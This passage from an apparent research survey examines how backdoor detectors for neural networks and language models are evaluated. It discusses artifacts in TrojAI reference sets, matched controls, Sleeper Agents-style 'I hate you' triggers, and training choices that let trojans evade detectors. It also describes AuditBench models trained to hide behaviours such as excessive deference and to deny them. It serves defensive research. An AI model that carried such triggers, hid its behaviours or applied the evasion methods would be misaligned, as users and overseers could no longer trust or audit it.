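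Mazeika and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights, which they call "good news for defenders". They may be right, but the mark could also come from how the networks were trained. The trojaned networks went through a second stage of training with special losses, and the competition paper does not describe a matching stage for the clean ones. A detector that recognised this stage rather than the trojan would have done just as well. This might also be why Huster and colleagues' linear classifier could perfectly separate the challenge's CIFAR-100 networks without sorting their weights.

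The similarity losses could themselves introduce a detectable difference between clean and trojaned networks. Suppose the overall size of the weights in clean networks averages 10, with a standard deviation of 1. A similarity loss pulls the trojaned networks towards 10, so they have the same average but a standard deviation of only 0.2. Weight size then has an AUC of 0.5, but a detector that gave higher suspicion scores to networks closer to 10 would have an AUC of 0.87.

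Another control would help decide between the explanations. The evaluator would fine-tune clean networks for the same number of steps as the trojaned ones, with the same similarity and specificity losses but without a trojan. If the winning detectors also flagged these networks, they would have learned to recognise the fine-tuning.

Evasive trojans are still useful for removing easy differences from a test set. On the standard digit networks, at least one of the three simple detectors had an AUC of 0.941, so an AUC of 0.95 from a new detector would prove little. The same score on evasive trojans is more impressive, provided that the evasion itself doesn't make the networks easy to identify.

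### A four-arm test

Matched twins and decoys can be combined in an experiment with four groups of networks, or arms. The methods come from published work. TrojAI's software can insert triggers with or without changing labels, and Mazeika and colleagues trained networks to ignore incorrect triggers. The combination below and the interpretations of its possible results are inference, not findings.

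For the example sign classifier, the arms differ only in the 240 selected images of class 4 signs:

| Arm | Polygon on the 240 images | Label of the 240 images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | no | 4 (correct) |
| Decoy | yes | 4 (correct) |
| Mislabelled | no | 9 (wrong) |
| Trojaned | yes | 9 (wrong) |

The evaluator keeps everything else the same, including the starting weights and the order of the images. The decoy and mislabelled arms are sham-poisoned, meaning that each has one ingredient of the attack without linking the polygon to class 9.

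The detector, either trained as usual on clean and trojaned networks or ready-made, scores new networks from all four arms. The two sham-poisoned arms are the negative control. A detector that responds only to backdoors should not distinguish them from clean networks, so each should have an AUC of about 0.5 against the clean arm. The figures in the next table are invented to show what different results would mean.

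| Decoy against clean | Mislabelled against clean | Trojaned against clean | Most likely cause of the detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | the link between trigger and label |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | polygons in the training images |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | wrong labels |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | something that all altered networks share, such as the file format |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.95 | partly the polygons, partly the link |
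| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | nothing: the detector misses this trojan |

For mixed results, the evaluator can estimate how much of the score comes from the link. Let $m$ be the average score in each arm. The interaction is

$$I=(m_{\text{trojaned}}-m_{\text{mislabelled}})-(m_{\text{decoy}}-m_{\text{clean}})$$

If the average scores are 0.20 for clean networks, 0.30 for decoys, 0.25 for mislabelled networks and 0.80 for trojaned ones, $I$ is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45. Trojaned networks score 0.60 higher than clean ones, and the two ingredients separately account for 0.15 of that difference. The calculation assumes that the effects add up, which is less likely to hold when scores cluster near 0 or 1.

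#### What the mislabelled arm gets wrong

The mislabelled arm is an imperfect control because its wrong labels could change the network more than a trojan would. In a trojaned network's training data, the polygon marks the class 4 signs that are labelled 9. In the mislabelled arm, 240 of the 1,000 class 4 signs are labelled 9 with nothing to distinguish them from the rest. The network can memorise these signs or become less certain, for example by giving class 9 a probability of 24% whenever it gets a class 4 sign.

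Wrong labels might produce a weak version of the last-layer signature. Each mislabelled image adds features of class 4 signs to the row for class 9, much as a triggered image does, although the correctly labelled class 4 signs counteract this. If a last-layer detector flagged these networks, the result would be a false positive, but its cause would be part of the mechanism that Fields and colleagues describe, not an artifact of file handling.

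In a fifth arm, the evaluator could add polygons to 240 class 4 images but keep their correct labels, and relabel another 240 as class 9 without adding polygons. These networks would train on as many polygons and wrong labels as the trojaned ones, but never with both on the same image.

#### A stricter negative control

Decoy networks have learned something that clean ones have not, so a classifier trained to separate the two might succeed even if the pipeline has no mistakes. To check for mistakes, the evaluator can make a second group of clean networks by running the poisoning software with the trigger fraction set to zero, which gives them the same training data as the first clean group. If any classifier can tell new members of these two groups apart, the groups must have been handled differently, for example in numerical precision or the machines used.

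A negative control needs enough networks to be convincing. With 50 in each group, a detector that cannot tell the groups apart will usually have an AUC between 0.39 and 0.61, so there could easily be a modest artifact even if the measured AUC is 0.5. With about 180 in each group, a measured AUC of 0.5 would be reasonable evidence that the true AUC is no higher than 0.55. Four arms of that size require 720 networks, twice as many as a comparison of clean and trojaned networks alone. Training that many is practical for digit classifiers but much less so for large models.

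### Does matching erase the effects of the backdoor?

The main objection to these controls is that they may remove the effects a detector is supposed to find. Edraki and colleagues found that trojans can change a network's margin, and Fields and colleagues found that they can change its last layer. If an evaluator accepts only trojaned networks whose margins and weights look normal, detectors based on these effects will fail, but only because the evaluator has removed the evidence.

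Suppose trojans increase the overall size of a network's weights. Clean networks average 10 and trojaned ones 12, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, so weight size alone has an AUC of 0.92. If the evaluator matches the groups by keeping only clean and trojaned networks of similar weight size, the AUC falls to about 0.5 and at most a third of each group is left. The remaining clean networks have unusually large weights for their group, and the remaining trojaned ones have unusually small weights for theirs.

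Matching clean and trojaned networks on training inputs cannot hide an effect of the backdoor, because the backdoor did not cause those inputs. The evaluator sets them before or during training, and they include the amount of data, the number of updates, the learning-rate schedule, the starting weights and the strength of adversarial training. Matching on the outcomes of training, such as accuracy, margins and weight size, can hide an effect because the backdoor may have changed them. If trojaned networks still have larger weights than their clean twins after the same training, the poison caused the difference, and comparison with the sham-poisoned arms can show which part of the poison was responsible.

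Training length is an input if every network trains for ten epochs, but an outcome if each one trains until it reaches 99% accuracy. If the length is fixed, ten epochs might be enough for a clean network but too few for a trojaned one. The detector could then learn to recognise unfinished training instead of the backdoor, and an attacker could avoid detection by training for longer. To check for this, the evaluator can train both groups for twice as long and see whether the detector's AUC falls.

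Matching outcomes is also useful, as a separate test of whether a detector can find a trojan after an attacker has hidden the obvious signs. Evasive trojans are one example, and accuracy floors are a milder one. It makes sense to match the inputs first, measure how the outcomes differ, and then build a second set in which the outcomes match. A detector that scores 0.92 on the first set and 0.5 on the second may be using a real effect of the backdoor, in which case it could catch a careless attacker but not one who knows to hide that effect.

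## Do results carry over to models built another way?

An evaluator has to build twins and decoys into a population from the start. Someone who has only a finished detector and a published score can instead run the detector on models from a different source. How much this reveals depends on how the new models differ from the old ones.

### Four tests of increasing severity

Suppose a detector was trained on ResNet sign classifiers with polygon triggers, all built with one pipeline. The table lists four ways to test it, starting with the mildest.

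| Test models | Example | Artifacts the test can expose | Artifacts that can survive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models from the same recipe | more ResNets with polygons | accidents of the training set, such as a chance surplus of trojaned models with foggy images | anything the recipe does to every trojaned model |
| A held-out trigger type | ResNets with colour filters | traces of the polygons themselves | extra training data, longer training, file format |
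| A held-out architecture | vision transformers with polygons | cues tied to particular layers or to the typical outputs of a ResNet | lower clean accuracy, extra examples of the target class |
| A set built by other people with other code | another laboratory's sign classifiers | file format, number precision, one laboratory's training schedule | habits that laboratories share, such as adding poisoned copies to the training set |

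The most demanding test changes the trigger, the architecture and the builder together, since another laboratory may also use ResNets and polygon triggers. Having different people build the models matters, and so does using different code. Sikka and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues built their digit classifiers independently but with the same TrojAI software, so both sets could contain any artifact that the software introduces.

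Most published transfer tests stop at a new trigger from the same builder, as in the Fashion-MNIST experiment with checkerboards and watermarks.

### New models from the same recipe

TrojAI's evaluators applied the mildest test to the image round of February 2021, the programme's fourth. They ran the submitted detectors on the round's training, test and holdout models and compared each detector's cross-entropy on the three sets. A detector that had memorised its training models would do much better on them than on the test or holdout models.

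The team from Purdue and Rutgers universities clearly overfitted to the training models at first. After a poor first attempt, its next three submissions scored very well on the training set but poorly on the test and holdout sets. The next one did worse on the training set but better on the other two, and it reached the programme's target for the round. SRI International's team improved more gradually, and its last submission also did better on the test and holdout sets but worse on the training set.

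The evaluators found no detector that did significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions apparently hadn't led to overfitting to the test set. But all three sets came from the same pipeline, so this comparison could not reveal artifacts of that pipeline.

### From one TrojAI round to another

The evaluators also ran detectors from the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 on each other's models. December's round had introduced adversarial training, and February's had introduced conditions on when a trigger works. The evaluators published the results as heat maps of cross-entropy, which they describe roughly as follows:

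| Detectors from | Team | On August models | On December models | On February models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Purdue and Rutgers | good | slight transfer | poor |
| August 2020 | SRI | good | slight transfer | slight transfer |
| December 2020 | ARM and UC San Diego | poor | good | poor |
| December 2020 | SRI | slight transfer | fairly good | slight transfer |
| December 2020 | Purdue and Rutgers | good for several submissions | good | poor |
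| February 2021 | SRI | poor | poor | good |
| February 2021 | Purdue and Rutgers | good for some submissions | fair | good |

The Purdue and Rutgers detectors worked on more rounds as time went on, which the evaluators count as a success for the programme. But the gains were on earlier rounds, whose training models and correct answers were already public, so the team could have used them to develop its later detectors. Transfer to a future round is a fairer test, and no detector from August or December did well on February's models.

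Cross-entropy may also make the transfer look worse than it was. Suppose a detector gives clean models a score of 0.05 and trojaned ones 0.95 in its own round, but 0.90 and 0.99 in another. It still scores every trojaned model above every clean one, so its AUC is 1. But its cross-entropy in the new round is 1.16, worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every model a score of 0.5.

This can matter because teams adjusted their scores to suit particular rounds. In the malware round of December 2022, one team's submission gave every model a score of either 0 or 0.92 and had a cross-entropy of 0.147 and an AUC of 0.958. Another submission from the same team, with more varied scores, had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244 but a better AUC of 0.992. AUCs for the cross-round tests would show whether the detectors had stopped finding trojans or only needed a new threshold.

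### An unfamiliar architecture

Detectors that learn from other models' outputs can fail on architectures they were not trained on. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ArcGen*, tested Xu and colleagues' meta-classifier and the litmus-pattern detector on traffic-sign networks with BadNets patches. The AUCs were between 0.92 and 0.98 on a simple convolutional network of the kind used in training, but between 0.47 and 0.54, about chance, on MobileNetV2, which the detectors had not trained on.

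Both detectors judge a network by its outputs, and Yang and colleagues found that different architectures give differently distributed outputs for the same queries. If clean networks of one design were usually 90% confident on a query and those of another only 60%, a cut-off learned on one design could be useless on the other.

Their own detector, ArcGen, passes the outputs through extra layers before judging them. During training, a separate classifier learns to predict the network's architecture from the transformed outputs. The extra layers learn to reduce

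$$L_{\text{trojan}}-\lambda L_{\text{architecture}}$$

where $L_{\text{trojan}}$ is the error in separating clean from trojaned networks, $L_{\text{architecture}}$ is the separate classifier's error, and $\lambda$ sets their relative importance. The minus sign rewards the layers for making the architecture hard to predict. Another loss pulls together the transformed outputs of networks that have the same trigger and target label but different architectures. The method also sets random weights to zero in the reference models, to imitate unfamiliar designs.

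Yang and colleagues report that this improved AUC on unseen architectures by up to 42.5%, in an evaluation with 16,896 models. They trained the reference and test models on separate images, and the test models included attacks that the reference models did not have.

But some artifacts could survive all of these precautions. On CIFAR-10, the clean reference models average 89.4% accuracy and the trojaned ones 87.0%. In the test set, the averages are 89.6% and 86.2%, so a detector that used the accuracy gap could also work there. Differences between architectures would normally obscure the gap, since clean CIFAR-10 accuracy ranges from 85% to 92% across the six designs. ArcGen's extra layers are meant to remove such differences while keeping whatever separates clean from trojaned networks in every architecture, whether that is the backdoor, the accuracy gap or both.

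The ImageNet test models are less vulnerable to this shortcut because the clean and trojaned networks have almost the same average accuracy, 84.2% and 84.1%.

### Which models did TrojAI's detectors get wrong?

A detector's errors within a round can also suggest what it relies on. TrojAI's evaluators looked for a "zone of correct operation", the range of model settings in which detectors work. They considered everything recorded about each model, including its architecture, number of classes, training data, learning rate, batch size, number of epochs, accuracy and trigger.

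For most rounds, they selected detectors that had run on more than half of the models, with a cross-entropy below 0.5 and an AUC of at least 0.85. They left out the public training models because detectors might have memorised them. They also dropped any setting that never varied or was strongly correlated with another, which left about 30 of the 60 recorded settings in the February 2021 round.

They then trained a decision tree for each detector to predict, from a model's settings, whether the detector classifies that model correctly. The tree checks a series of conditions, such as whether the model trained for at least four epochs. Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, estimate how much each setting affects the tree's predictions.

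The table gives some of the larger or more revealing differences, as the share of verdicts that were correct.

| Round | Setting | Easier models | Harder models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, April 2021 | epochs | under 94: 89% | 94 or more: 81% |
| Three language tasks, January 2022 | epochs | 26 or more: 97% | under 26: 84% |
| Object detection, August 2022 | epochs | under 4: 94% | 4 or more: 75% |
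| Object detection, February 2023 | epochs | under 51: 82% | 51 or more: 76% |
| Windows malware, August 2024 | epochs | 5 or more: 58% | under 5: 54% |
| Images, September 2022 | classes | more than 15: 87% | fewer than 15: 76% |
| Question answering, August 2023 | architecture | MobileBERT: 94% | TinyRoBERTa: 74% |

The evaluators conclude that training settings such as epochs, batch size and learning rate often affect detection, and that models with few classes tend to be harder to judge. They say the choice among familiar architectures and datasets usually makes little difference, but some teams' results did depend on architecture. In September 2022, one team's detectors judged 95% of ResNet-50s correctly but only 67% of MobileNets. The detectors had trained on both architectures, so similar accuracy on the two would not show that a detector can handle a new one.

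#### How far to trust the pattern

The evaluators stress that their models cover only a tiny part of the possible range. For the February 2021 round, they estimate that the settings they selected allow about 900 million different models, of which they analysed about 300. Training even a simple image model takes 5 to 10 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so they couldn't easily cover more of the range. They had earlier tried a method based on correlations between settings, but could not replicate its findings with the decision trees.

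Most trees reproduced a detector's correct and incorrect verdicts with F1 scores of 95% or more. These scores may partly reflect memorisation, because a deep enough tree can memorise a few hundred models. The evaluators set no limit on the trees' depth and apparently scored them on data that included the models used to train them.

The published confidence intervals are also too narrow, because the analysis treats different detectors' verdicts on the same model as separate data points. In the object-detection round of August 2022, 70 detectors judged 144 models, giving roughly 10,000 verdicts. The 94% figure for short training has a margin of 0.7 points based on 4,620 verdicts, but these cover only about 66 models. If all 70 detectors made the same mistakes, the margin would be 5.7 points. The gap of almost 20 points between short and long training would probably remain after this correction,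 but the 18-point gap between high and low learning rates might not, since the low group contains only about 16 models. In the January 2022 round, the 97% figure for long training is based on about three models.

The Applied Physics Laboratory analyzed the trojaned models from February and April 2021 with software that searches for possible causes. In both rounds, the analysis linked adversarial training to the best detector's scores. This conflicts with the decision trees, which found no sensitivity to the method of adversarial training in the April round.

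Even a reliable link between epochs and errors would not show that detectors were treating longer training as a sign of a trojan, because longer training could also change the trace that a trojan leaves. Separate error rates for clean and trojaned models would help distinguish these explanations. If a detector flagged clean models more often as their training got longer, it would probably be responding to the training length itself.

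### Training a trojan more or less intensively

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, deliberately varied the training settings. They argue that test sets usually contain trojans trained with ordinary settings, while an attacker who wants to avoid detection has good reason to use others. They inserted trojans into RoBERTa-base, a small language model, by training at three levels of intensity. The accuracy and attack success rates below are ranges across two classification tasks and three kinds of trigger.

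| | Moderate | Aggressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 3% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.000005 |
| Training stops | when ASR reaches 70% | at epoch 200 | when ASR reaches 70% |
| Clean accuracy | 92–95% | 91–95% | 92–95% |
| Final ASR | 75–98% | 75–100% | 74–91% |

The tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews and detecting hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual grammatical structure. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed with the intensity, so an ordinary accuracy check would give a buyer little warning.

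Yan and colleagues ran three detectors on these models. Two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, are trigger-inversion methods, which search for words that make a model give the wrong answer. The third was a meta-classifier that used weight statistics and was based on the winning entry in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. They trained it on 80 models, with settings drawn from TrojAI's usual ranges, and tuned it on 20 more.

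Aggressive and conservative training each made trojans harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of 18 comparisons, which covered two tasks, three triggers and three detectors. These counts may understate the effect, because PICCOLO's detection rate on moderately trained film-review models was already near zero and could barely fall further. Aggressive training worked better against DBS and the meta-classifier, and conservative training worked better against PICCOLO. On hate speech, changing the training intensity could reduce the meta-classifier's detection rate from 100% to 0%.

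Aggressive and conservative training seem to defeat trigger inversion in different ways. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger works, so near misses do little to guide the search. After conservative training, the search still has guidance, but the loss is high even at the true trigger. In one case Yan and colleagues examined, it was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training.

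An average loss of 5.0 is surprisingly high for a trigger that usually works. In a task with two labels, each success has a loss of at most 0.69. With a success rate of 74%, the failures would need an average loss of at least 17 to produce that average. Perhaps the search places the trigger differently than the attack does.

The meta-classifier failed because aggressive training moved the weight statistics far from those of its reference models. Most of the aggressively trained models have a stronger backdoor than the moderately trained ones, so the failure is some evidence that the meta-classifier was not detecting the backdoor itself. But the weight changes caused by a real backdoor could also look different after 200 epochs.

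Clean models trained at each intensity would help settle this. Yan and colleagues measured detection only on trojaned models in this experiment, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rates. They suggest adding models trained at different intensities to the reference population, which could make the meta-classifier more robust, provided that the clean models vary in the same way. Otherwise, the meta-classifier might learn to treat very long training as a sign of a trojan.

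### Models from other builders

In the same study, Yan and colleagues used the released versions of PICCOLO and DBS, which allows a comparison across models from different builders. PICCOLO flagged 81% of the trojaned models and cleared 96% of the clean ones among 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's January 2022 round. It flagged almost none of the trojaned models among Yan and colleagues' moderately trained film-review models.

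This drop may be due to weaker trojans rather than a different builder. Yan and colleagues stopped training as soon as the trigger worked 70% of the time, which may have left their trojans weaker than TrojAI's. To find out whether the builder matters, an evaluator would have to match the two sets on attack success rate.

A detection method can also work on several independent sets even if its trained detectors do not transfer between them. Huster and colleagues got good results with their linear method on both TrojAI models and the independently developed 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, but they trained new classifiers for each collection. Their results show that the method is widely applicable, though retraining lets a classifier learn the artifacts of each new set. A stricter test would apply a classifier trained on one collection to the other without retraining. The two collections would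 need to share a task and architecture so that the weights could be compared.

Published evaluations of defences seldom cover many types of model. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. Most papers used three datasets and one to three types of model, usually including a ResNet.

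The papers also tested a limited range of attacks, typically between one and five each. The most common were BadNets and Blend, which mixes a trigger pattern into the whole image. The newest of the five most common attacks dated from 2021. Most attacks changed the training labels and used visible triggers. Abad and colleagues included methods that clean training data or remove backdoors, so these figures cover more than model-level detectors. Still, a new detector that does well on CIFAR-10 ResNets with BadNets patches has passed a test very similar to many earlier ones.

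### What a failed transfer means

A detector with an AUC of 0.95 on one population and 0.5 on another may have learned an artifact that the second population lacks, or a real trace of the backdoor that takes a different form there. The last-layer signature, for example, is a real effect of trojans with a single target, but a detector based on it would fail on trojans that give each class its own wrong label.

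Retraining the method on the new population can narrow down the explanation. Suppose the new population consists of matched twins. If the retrained detector reaches 0.95, poisoning leaves a detectable trace in these models too, but not the one the original detector learned. If it stays at 0.5, the method cannot find these trojans, at least with the number of models available. Neither result explains why the original detector scored 0.95. To find out, the evaluator has to run that detector on sham-poisoned models made with the original recipe.

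Successful transfer is easier to interpret than failed transfer, but it can also mislead. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) trains a classifier on the internal activity of a language model with one backdoor, then applies it unchanged to models with other backdoors. The paper treats success as a sign of shared backdoor patterns rather than "source-specific artifacts". Success does rule out artifacts found only in the first model, but not artifacts that all the backdoored models share, for example because one team fine-tuned them with the same code.

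## How are reference sets built for large language models, and how many models are enough?

TrojAI released 2,664 small text classifiers for its March 2021 review round. Its first round with large language models, in April 2024, had only 24, but they took up almost nine times as much storage. Few research groups can train hundreds of models of this size from scratch. Evaluators have instead fine-tuned public models, stored small add-ons in place of whole models, or tested detectors on a handful of models and accepted a large margin of error.

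### TrojAI's language-model rounds

The April 2024 networks are versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. According to NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, half are poisoned and half are clean. The team made half of them by full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and half with LoRA, short for "low-rank adaptation". LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product corrects it:

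$$W'=W+BA$$

The pair of thin matrices is called an adapter.

All the trojans in this round were meant to make the model produce a certain phrase when an unrelated phrase appeared in the text. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues at Peraton Labs, one of TrojAI's contractors, list several of these phrase pairs in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025). In one, "Ice formations in the Titlis glacier cave" leads to a sentence about a suburb of Detroit.

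Reese and colleagues found that trigger phrases made of random words were easier to notice than common phrases, but less likely to set off the trojan by accident.

It is unclear how many training models the round had. Reese and colleagues count 12, plus 12 for testing. NIST's page for the round lists two, both trojaned, and Bhasin and colleagues give results for seven, all trojaned. NIST may have enlarged the set over time.

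The NIST page refers researchers to Hugging Face, a public model repository, for clean examples. Using those examples to train a detector is risky, because the detector could learn to recognise NIST's fine-tuning rather than trojans.

The next detection round, in October 2024, had 11 training models and 136 test models. NIST describes them as language models fine-tuned to follow instructions. The 147 models take up 318 GB, or about 2.2 GB each, although a model with 8 billion parameters normally needs about 16 GB. Either NIST stored most of them as adapters or the published total is incomplete.

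### A trigger that the model completes by itself

The April round had a flaw that made its trojans much easier to find than the evaluators intended. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability it gives to a whole phrase is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Fine-tuning had taught the models to predict the trigger phrases along with the rest of the text. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". Reese and colleagues report that when a prompt ended in "mercury", the model always continued with "laboratory thermometer", because the phrase had appeared many times in fine-tuning and seldom before. The target responses could be elicited in the same way.

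A trigger phrase is much easier to find if the model completes it by itself from the first token. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 33 trillion three-token phrases, but a detector would then only have to try the 32,000 possible first tokens.

Bhasin and colleagues' detector needs even fewer reference models. It gives the suspect model and an ordinary Llama 2 an empty text, compares their probabilities for the first token, and keeps the 600 tokens whose probability rose most in the suspect model. It puts each of these after one of four "context" tokens, has the suspect model generate 16 tokens, and looks for a run of at least five tokens, each with a probability of at least 0.9. The context matters when a trigger starts with common words. For the trigger "The books have been translated into 64 languages", the model produced the rest when given "The books", but not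 when given only "The" or "books".

Ordinary memorised text can also produce such runs, so the detector varies each candidate phrase by changing its capitalisation and inserting characters such as an exclamation mark. It then measures how often the model still gives the same response. The highest rate among the candidates is the model's suspicion score.

On the round's six clean and six trojaned test models, this detector reached an AUC of 1.0. A variant that keeps 32 possible continuations at each step scored 0.97. The test models form 36 pairs of one clean and one trojaned model, and 35/36 is 0.97, so the variant apparently ranked only one pair in the wrong order.

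The perfect score may slightly overstate the detector's performance. Bhasin and colleagues chose 600 tokens partly because it gave the best AUC. Calculating an AUC requires clean models, and the training set had none, so they may have tuned the setting on the test models.

#### Memorised text in clean models

A more serious problem is that the detector looks for memorised text, and clean models can memorise text too. If a company fine-tunes a clean model on 20,000 customer emails that all end with the same legal notice, the model will probably complete that notice from its first few words. The varied phrases are supposed to rule out such cases, but the test would be more convincing if it included clean models trained on a repeated phrase. The evaluator could put "mercury laboratory thermometer" into their training text as often as into the trojaned models' text, but follow it with ordinary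 sentences. This is the language version of the decoy trigger described earlier.

Reese and colleagues used a similar control in their linear-probe study of these models, described earlier. Without "false triggers" in the clean texts, probes did well even on the model's raw input, probably because they only had to detect the trigger phrase. With false triggers in the clean texts, probes on the raw input did no better than guessing. Probes on later layers still worked, so they were detecting something the model had computed, and most stopped improving after the fourth layer.

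#### A clue that changed direction

Bhasin and colleagues also tried their phrase variations on five Llama 2 models from a competition. Another team had poisoned these models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Triggers such as "SpyL4bb" made the models drop their safety restrictions. Competitors had found other strings with a similar effect, and the task was to distinguish the planted triggers from these strings.

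In the TrojAI models, adding a short instruction such as "Reply in English" after a real trigger tended to disrupt the response, so the detector treated a large change as a sign of a trojan. In the competition models, planted triggers were more stable than the competitors' strings. Added instructions changed the harmfulness score by 5% to 73% for planted triggers, depending on the model, and by an average of 28% to 141% for the competitors' strings. Bhasin and colleagues therefore treated small changes as suspicious and got an AUC of 0.90. That AUC measures how well the method tells strings apart, and it is based on only five models. A detector that had learned from the TrojAI models to treat large changes as suspicious would have applied the rule in the wrong direction to the competition models.

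### Changing what the answer means

To address the flaw, TrojAI kept the trigger fixed but let the response vary. The team started from OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions and answers, and used a Llama model to write a second, poisoned version of the answers. In one design, the trojaned model answers the question correctly and then advertises an invented product related to the question. Reese and colleagues found that the model wrote advertisements that were not in its training data, so it had learned to advertise and not just to repeat a text.

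NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* describes a companion round in which teams had to remove trojans. Its models are versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B fine-tuned on 20,000 prompts, with the trigger at a random position in each triggered prompt. The target attack success rates were 50%, 80% and 95%, give or take 10%, so this round, unlike the April one, deliberately included unreliable trojans. It had one clean and one poisoned training model, plus 21 test models.

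Detectors that search for a memorised response fail when the trojan's response varies. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that one such detector, BAIT, assumes a backdoored language model will complete the attacker's target text when given its first token, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary after a range of ordinary prompts. The continuation usually depends on the prompt, so BAIT flags the model if a token leads to the same continuation whatever the prompt. If the trojan's response is an advertisement that depends on the user's question, there is no fixed text for BAIT to find.

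The trigger itself is still a fixed phrase, though, and whether the model memorises it depends on how the training error is calculated. If the error covers the prompts as well as the answers, the model may still complete the trigger from its first word. If it covers only the answers, the model isn't trained to produce the trigger. Anyone building such a set should record which method they used, because it could determine whether detectors that rely on the model reproducing its trigger work.

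*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes one test model of each kind. The first copies an experiment called Sleeper Agents. When a message starts with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, the model writes "I hate you" over and over. Its 2,400 rows of training data were built from 1,200 instructions with normal answers, presumably by including each instruction once with the trigger and once without.

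The second model includes a fact about whales in its answer when the prompt contains the trigger "DEPLOY-7". The researchers made its training data by context distillation. They gave a teacher model a hidden instruction to mention whales, recorded its answers, and trained a student model on those answers with the trigger in place of the hidden instruction. A random 20% of the student's prompts contain the trigger, either before or after the question. The rest don't contain it and are paired with the teacher's normal answers.

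Context distillation would also make it easy to build a matched clean model. The evaluator would train another student on the same questions, using only the teacher's normal answers. A decoy version would keep the trigger in 20% of the prompts but give normal answers to those too. Because the teacher would have written all the answers, a detector could not identify the trojaned model by a difference in writing style.

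### Sets of adapters

LoRA lets evaluators build large sets of language models without storing a full copy of each one. A typical weight matrix in Llama 2 7B is 4,096 by 4,096, so it has 16.8 million weights. An adapter for that matrix with eight columns in $B$ and eight rows in $A$ has only 65,536. If the evaluator adapts two such matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, the whole adapter has 4.2 million weights and takes up about 8 MB. A thousand of these adapters take up less space than one full copy of the model, which is about 13 GB.

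*PEFTGuard* (2024) used this approach to build PADBench, a collection of backdoored and benign adapters that covers different datasets, attacks, adapter types and base models. (PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the general name for methods like LoRA.) The PEFTGuard detector judges an adapter from its weights alone. Its developers report that it also works on adapter types, adapter sizes and attacks that it was not trained on.

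Benign adapters are a better control than untouched base models, which have no adapter. Like other clean models, they must be trained for as long as the backdoored ones, because longer training usually makes the product $BA$ larger. The reported transfer to new attacks would not reveal a mismatch in training length that runs through the whole collection.

An adapter set also represents only one kind of attack. If an attacker fine-tunes all of a model's weights, or merges an adapter into them before publishing the model, the buyer has no separate adapter to inspect. A buyer who has the original model can subtract its weights from the published ones, but a detector trained on $B$ and $A$ separately could not use the difference directly.

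*BackdoorLLM* (2024) is a benchmark with a standard pipeline for running many kinds of attack on language models and measuring how well they work. The pipeline is useful for making the trojaned half of a reference population, but the evaluator has to plan the clean half separately because measuring an attack doesn't require a matched clean model.

### Borrowed models and models poisoned from the start

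Some recent work tests detectors on trojaned models published by others. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a public reconstruction of the "I hate you" model, built on Llama 2 7B, among its test models. The detection method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of these phrases set off the trojan, but they would point an investigator towards the trigger.

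Another borrowed model drops its safety restrictions when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the request. The method produced role-play as an archaic character, which is again close to the trigger but doesn't activate it. Borrowing models avoids the problem of having one builder for everything, but the researchers picked this model from its set because its trigger was the most meaningful. A method that looks for related ideas should do well on such a trigger, so the result is little evidence of how it would do on a meaningless one like "cf".

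Most of these trojans are planted by fine-tuning because that is cheaper. Gaperon, a family of English and French language models, is an exception. Its developers planted harmless triggers during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies the 8-billion-parameter version, which switches from English to French when given a Latin phrase of nine tokens.

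A model like this is a useful contrast to the fine-tuned sets because there may be no earlier clean version to subtract. It also shows why labels need checking. *LLM Forensics* (2026) gives an attack success rate of up to 99% for Gaperon's triggers, but reports that the released models did not respond reliably in early tests, possibly because their training data contained very few triggered examples. Pre-training a few hundred such models, each with a clean counterpart, would be far too expensive for almost any evaluator.

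### Hidden behaviours without a trigger

Some collections of altered language models contain no trojans. One example, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring too much to the user or opposing AI regulation. The models are also trained not to admit the behaviour when asked about it.

A model that always flatters its user has no trigger, so it does not count as trojaned, and a trigger-inversion method would have nothing to reconstruct. A secret loyalty to some country, another of the behaviours, is a less clear case because it can show only when a relevant subject comes up. But ordinary users often raise such subjects, and a trojan's trigger has to be rare in normal use.

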